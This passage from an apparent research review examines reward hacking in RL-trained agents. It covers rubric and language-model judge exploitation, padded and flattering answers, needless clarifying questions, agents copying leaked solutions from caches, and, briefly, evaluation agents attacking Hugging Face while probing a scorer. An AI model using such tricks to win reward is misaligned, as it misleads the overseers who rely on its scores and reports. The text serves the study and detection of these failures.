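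Even in untrained models, TKQR and coverage can move in opposite directions. When Jin and colleagues let the models reason before each question, TKQR rose for all seven, but coverage fell for four. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from about 11 turns to six, and its TKQR improved from 0.35 to 0.41, while its coverage dropped from 32% to 19%. This is not reward hacking, because no reward was involved, but it suggests that an agent trained mainly on efficiency could look better while learning less from the stakeholder. A reward based on coverage alone would avoid that error, though an agent could then keep questioning people until they refused to continue.

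Training could also produce an agent that is overfit to the dataset. Every scenario is a website with hidden needs from the same three categories, and the existing models hardly ever asked about appearance. A stock question about colours and layout would probably raise the score quickly. That would be an improvement for websites, but it wouldn't mean the agent had become better at following up on what a nurse or an accountant says.

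### What silence earns

The *clarify-rl* project, whose reward includes credit for asking few questions, is a hackathon entry with self-reported results, so its value here is as a worked example. Its full score for a plan in valid format is

$$R = 0.50\,M + 0.20\,I + 0.15\,Q + 0.15\,N$$

where M, the largest component, is the match between the plan's fields and the true values, and I, Q and N are the credits for information gained, few questions and no invented values.

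The score an agent can get without asking questions depends on how the components are defined for that case. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1, M is the share of correct fields, I is the share of missing critical fields that the questions reveal, and Q is 1 when there are no questions. An agent that asks nothing, copies what the request states and leaves the rest blank then gets 0 for I and 1 for both Q and N. Its total score is 0.30 plus half the share of fields that the request states.

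In this example, a plan has ten fields. One user's request states four of them, and the other six are all critical. The table compares asking no questions with interviews that use every allowed question, which reduces Q to 0.

| What the agent does | Field match | Information | Few questions | No inventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Learns one missing field | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
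| Learns two | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Learns all six | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The weights reward a good interviewer far more than a silent agent, but agents usually interview poorly when training begins. In this example, an agent that uses all its questions has to find at least 30% of the missing fields before asking improves its reward. Of the seven models that Jin and colleagues tested, only one found that large a share of the hidden requirements, and only when it did not reason first. Their task was different, however, and most of the models stopped well before the limit. If an agent kept half the credit for asking few questions, the threshold would fall to 15%, which several of the models still did not reach.

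GRPO could make this early disadvantage permanent. In a group with seven silent attempts at 0.50 and one weak interview at 0.43, the interview has an advantage of about −2.65, so the update discourages asking. Once all the attempts in a group are silent and produce equally good plans, nothing in the group encourages the agent to start asking again. A silent agent does lose reward elsewhere, as the project's write-up maintains, because it gives up the information component and most of the field match, but the loss is too small to make a clumsy interview worthwhile.

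Whether this trap exists depends on how Q is defined. If Q were zero for an agent that asked no questions, that agent would score 0.35 in the example, less than even an agent that used every question to learn one field. Q could still be higher for a single easy question than for a thorough interview, so the designers would also need to check how the next few questions are scored.

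## Experiments on rubrics and language-model judges

Once an agent has finished its interviews, it has to write a specification, and no target database or agreed price exists to compare the document with. Developers often give the grading to a language-model judge with a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way of turning the judge's answers into a reward. For each criterion k with weight w_k, the judge answers g_k = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The reward is

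$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

so a document earns credit for each feature it has and each fault it avoids.

Suppose the hospital's rubric gives 3 points for stating who approves transfers and when staff may skip approval, 2 points for listing the data each department needs, and −1 for including a requirement that no department wanted. A draft names billing as the approver, says nothing about skipping approval, lists the data and invents a chat feature that no department wanted. It should score 1 on a scale from −1 to 5, which is 0.33 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the judge overlooks the part of the first criterion about skipping approval, the draft scores 4, or 0.83 after rescaling.

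Even if the judge reads every line correctly, this rubric gives full marks to a specification that ignores all of IT security's password rules, and the rubric's weights may not match the departments' priorities.

### Credit that better judges refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using GRPO with 16 attempts at each question. Every question had its own rubric. Each answer served one person, so the study has no conflicting stakeholders. In each field they trained the model twice, changing only the judge that supplied the reward, which they call the training verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

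A panel of three newer models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. The panel was not fully independent of the two training verifiers, since OpenAI made both of them and GPT-5.4.

| Field | Training verifier | Agreement with panel before training | New credit that the whole panel refused |
|---|---|---|---|
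| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last column is the exploitation rate. Every 25 updates, the researchers collected the criteria that the training verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

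A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the model was learning to fool its verifier. When a model stops improving, it earns fewer genuine new credits, so the false ones make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. The reward curves are better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly so. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 updates, but was 0.36 after 450. Training improved the answers at first, but later it raised only the weak verifier's grades.

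Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316. Each condition had only one training run, but the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points when the researchers repeated the weak medical condition with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

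Mahmoud and colleagues define verifier failure as the training verifier giving credit that better judges refuse. In one example, a criterion required at least three distinct items, each with an explanation, and the verifier accepted an answer that only mentioned several examples. The hospital draft that named an approver but no exception would get undeserved credit in a similar way. Across 53,447 verifier failures, the verifiers accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement in 36%, treated something unstated as stated in 35%, and accepted a related but different claim in 29%. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

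Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper decline when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% near update 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Strictness alone could not explain these opposite trends, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. On science questions, the score from Sonnet dropped 22 points from its peak. By the end of training, the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

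Real judges have many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced the weaknesses themselves. One judge graded each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks with each of four features, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. After training with the bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

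The model generally began exploiting a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words around update 116, but a bonus for self-praise only at update 478. The experiment shows how a bias can enter training but not how often this happens, because a fixed bonus of 0.5 is cruder than an ordinary judge's preferences. It also suggests that an agent writing specifications would first exaggerate things that good documents tend to have anyway, such as long lists of features.

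### Correct credit for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues' second category, rubric limitations, covers cases where the judge applies the rubric correctly and the better answer still loses. They compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. On 304 of the 432 questions that remained after excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model's answer with the rubric and the untrained model's answer without it. On eight, the preferences were reversed.

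For example, the share of satisfied criteria that call for advice to consult a doctor rose from 26% to 60%, the largest gain of any category. The credit is correct because the answers do contain the advice. But a model can easily add a stock sentence like this to any answer, and doing so does not make the rest of the answer accurate.

During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The panel, which judged answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric, raised its rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered its ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

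The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including content and only about 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The trained model satisfied 15 percentage points more of the criteria for content and 2 points fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults.

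The result is probably due partly to the instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to penalise padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. No human readers confirmed these preferences. The longer answers contained more false claims, but apparently only because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of an answer's claims that were false was unrelated to how well it satisfied the content criteria.

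The effect was weaker on HealthBench, where criteria about faults carry 22.5% of the weight. The panel switched its preference from the trained to the untrained model on 237 of 718 questions when it judged without the rubric, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the idea that missing penalties cause the problem, but the two sets of rubrics differ in other ways, and nobody has yet changed only the weight a rubric gives to faults.

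### Plans for several travellers

With several stakeholders, a judge also has to decide how much each one's satisfaction counts. Zheng and colleagues tested how reliably judges do this with travel plans for groups of two, three, five and eight people whose wishes conflicted. They made 60 plans of low, medium and high quality from five real requests. They produced 55 variants of each plan, altering the wording, layout or order of presentation without changing the itinerary or which wishes it met. A reliable judge would give all variants of a plan the same score. As a baseline, the researchers submitted each original plan five times unchanged.

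Three language-model judges scored the plans from 1 to 10. For plans of medium and high quality, the variance of the scores across variants rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight, but it was highest with five, at 1.28. With eight travellers, a score typically differed from the average by about one point, and rewording caused 2.6 times as much variance as resubmitting the same text. All the plans came from only five requests.

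One plan served a photographer, a person with limited mobility and someone on a tight schedule who wanted to see popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed these three people raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

Zheng and colleagues trace part of this variation to the weights that a judge implicitly gives each person. Let u_i be the satisfaction of person i, and let η_i be the amount by which that person's weight drifts from one reading to the next. The drifts add up to zero, since more weight for one person means less for the others. If every weight drifts with the same variance σ_η² and every pair of drifts is equally correlated, the variance this adds to the score for n people is

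$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_\eta^2\,\operatorname{Var}_i(u_i)$$

where the last factor measures how unequally the plan satisfies them. Suppose a hospital specification gives the nurses 9, billing 9 and IT security 1. With equal weights it scores 6.3, but moving a tenth of the total weight from the nurses to IT security lowers the score to 5.5. A specification that gives every department 5 scores 5 whatever the weights are.

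However, when Gemini 3 Flash had to state its weights, their drift explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in its scores. Most of the variance came from its estimates of how satisfied each traveller would be. The drift affected some individual scores more. With eight travellers, it moved one score in 20 by at least 38% of a standard deviation.

The next table gives the variance of Gemini 3 Flash's scores across variants of the medium and high-quality plans, for three ways of scoring.

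| What the judge does | Two travellers | Five travellers | Eight travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one overall score | 0.45 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Scores each traveller's satisfaction and chooses the weights | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Scores each traveller's satisfaction; weights are equal | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

For the larger groups, scoring the travellers individually produced most of the improvement, and fixing the weights added a smaller gain. For pairs, a single overall score was the most stable.

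Equal weights are stable but take no account of how demanding each person's needs are. Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DecompR, sets the weights from the request, before anyone scores a plan, and gives more weight to people who are harder to satisfy. If d_i is the difficulty of person i's demands, that person's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}$$

where a larger τ makes the weights more equal. In the paper's example, three travellers with difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 have satisfactions of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights give the plan 0.72. With τ = 2, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the plan gets only 0.55 because it neglects the most demanding traveller. At the hospital, the same rule would favour a department that presented its preferences as strict requirements, so billing could gain influence by listing more of them.

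The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 6,000 group travel requests, using a different scoring method for each run. They tested the results on 650 other tasks:

| Reward | Group satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric of general qualities | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
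| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

Training with three of the four rewards produced plans that satisfied the group better overall but were less fair than before training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that noise in the rewards caused this loss of fairness. But noise would be as likely to raise fairness as to lower it, and fairness fell under all three. The pattern would be better explained if the rewards consistently favoured plans that please the easily satisfied travellers. Even the pattern is uncertain, though, because the losses are all under two points and the paper gives no margins of error.

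DecompR improved both satisfaction and fairness, but separating satisfaction from weights may not be the reason. It also used tools and programs to check facts and constraints, and no run included those checks without the separation. Compared with the single overall score, DecompR's gain in fairness rose from 3% on easy tasks to 11% on hard ones, while its gain in satisfaction shrank from 11% to 6%, so the paper's claim that DecompR's advantage grew on harder tasks is true only of fairness.

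This is the closest known experiment to the hospital case. However, the request already states the travellers' wishes, so the model never has to discover them. The paper also doesn't track the training reward against a held-out measure, so it can't show whether the less fair plans were reward hacking. An agent could plausibly exploit judges like these, for example by always discussing the travellers in whichever order scores highest, but the researchers did not check their trained models for such patterns.

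### Needs that the document leaves out

A judge of travel plans can compare each plan with the travellers' wishes, but a judge of a hospital specification may have only a general description of the project. The literature review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes work in which Llama 2 rated requirements on nine qualities from an international standard, including completeness. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt in that work contained a project description and a single requirement. The model agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. Llama 2 is an old model, but no model can detect that a requirement is missing from the document if it sees only one requirement at a time.

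Showing the judge the whole document may not help much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined judges of medical notes written by AI. A judge can point to the passage that contains a wrong dose, but has no passage to point to when a symptom is missing. When a panel checked possible errors in the notes, it upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models in general were poor at detecting missing text. They did much better when placeholders marked the gaps, but adding placeholders to a specification requires already knowing what it lacks.

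No known study has trained an agent against a judge of requirements documents, so applying these findings to the hospital is an inference. If the judge rarely notices omissions, nearly every draft will get credit for a criterion such as "the specification is complete". Credit that every attempt earns has no effect on GRPO's update, so the other criteria determine what the agent learns. If these mostly reward content for being present, as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics did, the agent will probably learn to add plausible features. It will get little reward for finding out about the emergency rule.

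A judge that also read the interview transcript could catch needs that a department mentioned and the agent left out, but not needs that never came up. It might even favour an agent that asks fewer questions, because that agent hears fewer needs and so has fewer to account for in its document.

In the medical-notes study, judges did better when they first listed the content they expected and then checked for each item. In a simulated hospital, the hidden needs can serve as that list. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that the list matters more than writing skill. When they showed the untrained model the rubric before it answered the medical questions, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, about twice the highest score in the run with the weak verifier. The model could already write most of what the rubric required and mainly lacked information about what to include. A requirements agent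 has to get this information from the interviews.

### Whether stronger judges would be enough

GPT-4o-mini is an old and inexpensive model, so one could reasonably expect today's judges to avoid most of these problems. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since the exploitation rate with the strong verifier was much lower and did not grow. The remaining 15–28% may even overstate the strong verifier's mistakes, because the panel is not clearly right when they disagree. On about 3,200 medical criteria graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

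Better verification also limited the decline in answer quality. According to judges without the rubric, training with the weak verifier lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong verifier. But a judge that applies an incomplete rubric more accurately still rewards the wrong things. Even in science, answers from the model trained with the strong verifier beat the untrained model's in only 37.6% of comparisons.

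Stronger models might also write better rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that require a definite answer that the supplied evidence doesn't support. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant that the drug never works. An attacking model that read the rubric answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

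Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 questions, this happened to 26% of the rubrics from GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of the eleven models that wrote rubrics, and to 8% of those from Claude Opus 5, the strongest. These rates are rough, since changing how the researchers checked for dishonesty on a harder set of 45 questions moved the rate for the same answers from 33% to as much as 76%. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas an agent in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses through rewards. The trend still suggests that better models write rubrics that are harder to exploit, at least when they have all the relevant evidence.

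Omitted needs are harder to detect because the relevant evidence may be missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists missing two valid entries and restored them only 10–15% of the time. More capable models were more willing to add entries but no better at finding the missing ones. A specification reviewer with the same tendency would suggest more features but would be no more likely to suggest the emergency rule.

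## Case reports from training runs and live systems

Some evidence of reward hacking comes from teams that were not studying it. A team trains an agent for another purpose, notices odd behaviour, fixes the checker and describes the episode in an appendix. Such a report can show that a behaviour occurs in realistic training, but usually not how often, because nobody counts the attempts in which it didn't occur. It rarely identifies the cause either, because teams trying to get a run working again tend to change several things at once.

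Published cases are also a selected group, because someone had to look at the transcripts, recognise a fault and choose to write about it. Crude tricks are easier to notice than subtle ones. A reviewer will notice an interviewer that keeps telling the nurses how sorry it is, but the transcript of one that never asks about emergencies looks normal. Teams also have more reason to describe a problem they solved than one they still have.

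### Sympathy in place of information

In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to interview patients and reach a diagnosis within ten turns. Each conversation had one simulated patient, played by a separate copy of the same model and instructed to reveal its problems gradually. Filters discarded 13.8% of the conversations because the patient failed to follow its role.

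Another copy of the model graded every turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, and a program combined the grades into a weighted average. In the final version, safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each had a weight of 1, information gathering 0.8 and empathy 0.5. A second reward at the end depended on the diagnosis.

Early in training, the model sometimes repeated sympathetic statements that raised its empathy score but contained little information. The researchers noticed this by reading roughly 50 high-reward conversations a day. In response, they adjusted the weights and the veto rules, which replace the average with a penalty when a turn is unsafe or medically wrong. They report that later reviews confirmed the changes worked, but give no counts from before or after.

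Reading high-scoring conversations is a sensible way to look for hacking, but 50 a day is a small sample. At the published batch size and speed, uninterrupted training would produce at least 9,600 conversations a day, so the reviewers read no more than about one in 200. In a day's reading, they would almost certainly have found a habit that appeared in a tenth of the high-scoring conversations, but they had only about a 5% chance of finding one that appeared in one in a thousand.

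A separate test with simulated patients gives some idea of what the repaired reward taught:

| Model | Empathy | Coverage of relevant questions | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.2 | 33.5 | 49 |
| After training | 93.8 | 38.5 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 46.0 | 60 |

All three scores improved, so training made the agent a better doctor overall. But empathy rose by 51 points and coverage by only five, even though the reward gave more weight to information gathering. Warmth is probably easier to learn than good questioning. Five annotators without medical training also preferred the trained model's manner to that of four other models, so the empathy gain wasn't merely an artefact of the judge. Two physicians rated its clinical skill about as highly as that of the best alternative. Lai and colleagues found that the trained agent's most common failure was omission,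 such as recommending a next step before asking which medicines the patient was taking.

In one of their examples, a patient with a suspected narrowing of a kidney artery refused a scan because of privacy concerns and openly asked for alternatives. The agent asked about her kidney function and symptoms but ignored her request. The judge noted the omission in its critique, but the turn still earned 0.72 out of 1. Under the published weights, a perfect grade for completeness would have added less than 0.05. This isn't clearly hacking, since the agent may have planned to return to the request later, but the reward gave it little reason to address the request at all.

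The judge's rankings correlated only weakly with the physicians', at a little over 0.24 on a sample of 40 cases.

### Clarifying questions that nobody needed

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation between two people. The model had no stakeholders to serve, because the aim was to imitate a person, not to help one. An untrained copy of the same model judged each reply against the real one, giving up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all of the real reply's information.

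The trained model wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed details needlessly and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. It also put several alternative replies in parentheses and repeated recent turns word for word. The scoring rule may explain the alternatives, since a reply that covers several possibilities is more likely to include the right one, and neither criterion directly penalised added text.

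The clarifying questions are the most relevant part for agents that gather requirements. Asking questions is their job, so a reviewer would be slower to see a pointless question as a fault. An agent could learn to make an interview look careful by asking for information it already has.

Gandhi and colleagues detected the problem by comparing the judge's scores with two held-out measures. The log-probability in the table measures how much probability the model assigns to the person's actual reply, and values closer to zero are better. The last column shows how often human annotators preferred the model's reply to the person's.

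| Training | Judge's score (out of 2) | Log-probability of real reply | Preferred to real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, model replies directly | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, model reasons first | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |

Two annotators judged 100 replies from each model, and neither of the judge-trained models won a single comparison. Their replies were therefore probably worse, which log-probability alone could not establish. A model that settles on one good style assigns lower probability to other good replies, which lowers this measure even if its own replies are no worse. Letting the model reason before replying raised the judge's score but made the log-probability much worse, so the model seems to have used the extra reasoning to raise that score.

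On 100 samples, the judge's scores for both criteria correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 50 samples. These figures are respectable for a small judge, but the researchers measured them before training.

Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks. The researchers also added a reward based on length, but other hacks then appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but it was too expensive and its usage limits were too strict for training. Training the model on the real replies instead of using the judge gave better results. A hospital would need a large record of good interviews to do the same.

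### Copied code, with a denominator

Unlike those two reports, *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of attempts that contained a shortcut, although its data come from coding. The researchers trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of work at once. In one part, CodeWorld, an agent reads a product requirements document and implements the feature across several files. The agent has only the document to work from, with no simulated user to question. A program runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise.

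Some agents found the finished code in build folders, installed packages or caches, and copied it into place. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues found the copying in the records of training attempts, though they don't explain how they separated copied solutions from original ones. They removed the leaked code, along with version histories that exposed fixes in related tasks, and protected the test files against tampering.

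The two percentages imply that an attempt with copying was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The higher percentage better reflects what the model was learning, because training reinforces rewarded attempts. A reviewer who sampled all attempts at random would have found copying in about one in eight, and might have thought it a minor problem.

These figures come from a single run in which the answers happened to be accessible, so they can't be applied to interviews or negotiations. The closest equivalent at the hospital would be a simulated interview in which the agent could open a file listing the hidden needs.

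The same project also trained agents to do office work, such as managing email and calendars, for one user per task. Programs and a language-model judge scored each attempt between 0 and 1, and any score of 0.70 or more counted as 1. At update 93, one attempt earned the full reward even though the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns. By update 95, all 256 office attempts used for training had rejected calls, as did 94% of their turns. The problem became obvious when the reward then collapsed.

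The researchers fixed the problem on their third try. They first went back to an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call, but training deteriorated again. They then shortened the attempts, and the reward collapsed a third time. Finally, they ended any attempt at its first malformed call and gave it a reward of zero. Training stayed stable for the next 100 updates.

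Zhang and colleagues blame lenient grading and treat this case separately from reward hacking, which seems right because a malformed call earned nothing by itself. The checker failed to discourage an error, as it did when the smaller seller in Bergemann and colleagues' study accepted losing deals. The rule that turned a score of 0.70 into 1 may have contributed, since an attempt could lose nearly a third of its marks and still count as perfect.

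Lenient grading may be only part of the cause. In a later experiment, the researchers trained on one kind of task at a time instead of mixing them in each update. The reward on office tasks again fell to zero amid failed tool calls, even though that stage of training already penalised malformed calls. Mixing the tasks prevented the collapse.

### Two cases with less detail

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that operate a simulated phone with 12 apps for one user. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of actions that human annotators prepared. Programs compare exact values such as identification numbers, and a language-model judge assesses free text. The judge was the vulnerable part because an assistant's outputs could confuse it. The published checker includes safeguards against such hacking.

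In validation on 450 hand-labelled attempts, a language-model judge alone was right about only 53% of the attempts it passed, compared with 99% for the full checker. If those attempts were typical, an agent trained with the judge alone would receive almost half of its rewards for failures, even before it learned to exploit the judge.

The other case is a hackathon project on fraud detection, with self-reported results. Its first version detected 100% of fraud, with 36% false alarms. A detector that flags every payment also catches all fraud, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If the 36% refers to legitimate payments and 10 in 1,000 payments are fraudulent, the detector would raise about 366 alarms per 1,000 payments, 356 of them false. That might satisfy a bank's fraud team but would not satisfy its customers. It is unclear from the two percentages whether the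 detector learned to exploit an incomplete reward or its designers set the threshold too low.

### Agents in live use

All these cases come from training or testing, and none involves a negotiation, procurement, customer-service or requirements agent that drifted while working for real clients. One test did reach a live system. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

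The lack of a deployed case here is weak evidence that deployed agents behave well, because drift would be hard to see in live use. Companies often deploy models whose weights no longer change, so any bad behaviour is present from the first day and clients have no earlier behaviour to compare it with. To detect a change, the company would have to run the old and new versions on similar cases and score both on a held-out measure.

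Because their program had access to both negotiators' reservation prices, Liu and colleagues could count the worthwhile deals that failed. A procurement department sees the price it paid and perhaps the offers it refused, but not the lowest price the supplier would have accepted. If its negotiating agent starts closing quickly on poor terms, the records will show more signed contracts and shorter negotiations, and many managers would welcome both.

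Customer-service teams have more data, but much of it resembles the score the agent may have trained on. A satisfaction rating rewards a pleasant conversation, and a count of closed cases includes customers who gave up. An agent that learned to please a simulated customer could do well on both without solving the customer's problem.

Missing requirements may take the longest to notice. Suppose the hospital's agent never asks what should happen when a patient needs a bed at night and no one is working in billing. The specification looks complete, programmers build from it, and the fault shows up months later as a delayed transfer. Other staff may blame the programmers or decide that their own needs have changed. The billing staff may report that the software is excellent, because their approval rule works as they asked.

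Even a company that found such a fault might not publish it. The transcripts contain confidential prices or personal details, and admitting that an agent bargained badly could expose the company to claims from its clients.

### Patterns across the reports

Two independent reports, by Lai and colleagues and by Gandhi and colleagues, describe agents that offered courtesy or reassurance in place of useful content. Both teams used small Qwen models as agent and judge, so the two cases may reflect a shared weakness. The controlled experiments on rubrics found other kinds of padding with different judges, which makes the broader pattern more credible than it would be from these two cases alone.

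*Maco-RL* and the earlier *MiMo-V2.6* also describe agents that recovered answers left in their environment, both in software work. Language-model judges gave credit too easily in Zhang and colleagues' office tasks and in Froger and colleagues' test, although the first case is probably not hacking. For the dialogue model and the office agent, the first fix did not end the problem. Only the fraud detector had a high headline score that hid the cost of its errors. The evidence for adaptation to a particular simulated user is stronger, because Zeng and colleagues tested it with a controlled comparison.

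None of these cases involves an agent that raised its score by favouring one stakeholder over another. The medical interviewer, the office agent and the phone assistant each served one person at a time, so they had no opportunity to.

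## Tests that separate drift from real success

When an agent's training score rises, the agent may be getting better at its job or only at satisfying its checker. It is often hard to tell which from transcripts, because an interviewing agent that avoids the difficult topic can still sound competent. A diagnostic test changes one part of the setup, such as the model that plays the other party, to see whether the improvement remains.

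### Changing the partner or the judge

An agent that has learned the quirks of one simulated partner should lose its advantage with another. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used this test in *SOTOPIA-RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to hold conversations between two characters with private goals. GPT-4o rated how much each remark helped the agent's goal, the relationship and the exchange of knowledge. They then trained a smaller model to predict the average of these ratings and used its predictions as the reward.

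The team then tested the agent on 14 difficult scenarios with five partners and five judges. Judges scored how well it achieved its goal from 0 to 10, and the table shows its gain over the imitation-trained model that reinforcement learning started from.

| Model swapped in | Gain with it as partner | Gain with it as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained Qwen2.5-7B | +0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | – | +1.49 |
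| GPT-4o | +1.48 | +1.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.17 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.38 | +0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.86 |

Yu and colleagues cite the consistent gains as evidence that no reward hacking occurred. This is reasonable for the judges, since all five gave clearly higher scores after training, although GPT-4o had supplied the training labels. The gains are much less even across partners. The gain with Claude is smaller than the difference between two published scores for the trained agent with GPT-4o as its partner (7.17 and 7.39), so it could be noise. With Claude, the average over all seven judged qualities fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

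Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, later tested the method against newer opponents. They didn't have the original agent play. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with their own implementation of the method, as a baseline for a rival one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge throughout, and these are the goal scores on the difficult scenarios:

| Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After Sotopia-RL |
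|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 5.17 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 3.94 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.34 |

The gain was large against the model the agent was trained from, but it disappeared against the two strongest opponents. Against GPT-5.5, the agent did worse than with imitation training alone. GPT-5.5 scored 6.95 when it took the agent's place against the same opponent, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain this result.

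On a larger set of 259 held-out scenarios, the retrained agent outperformed the untrained model against every opponent, by 4.4 to 8.0 percentage points. It also did better in scenarios with more than two characters, achieving its goal 64.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the untrained model. But imitation alone had produced most of both gains.

The claim of no reward hacking holds up fairly well for judges but poorly for partners. A team has less reason to tune a competitor's method than its own, so the new results are not a perfect replication. Wang and colleagues' own method also did worse against the strongest opponent: their Qwen3-8B agent fell from 6.58 to 5.94 against GPT-5.5 on the difficult scenarios. An agent that trains with weak partners may do worse against strong ones because it never practised against them, which is a failure to generalise and not necessarily hacking.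 Liu and colleagues dealt with a similar ambiguity by having GPT-5.4 bargain against the same tougher seller as their trained buyer. If the comparison agent loses about as much, the new partner is probably just harder.

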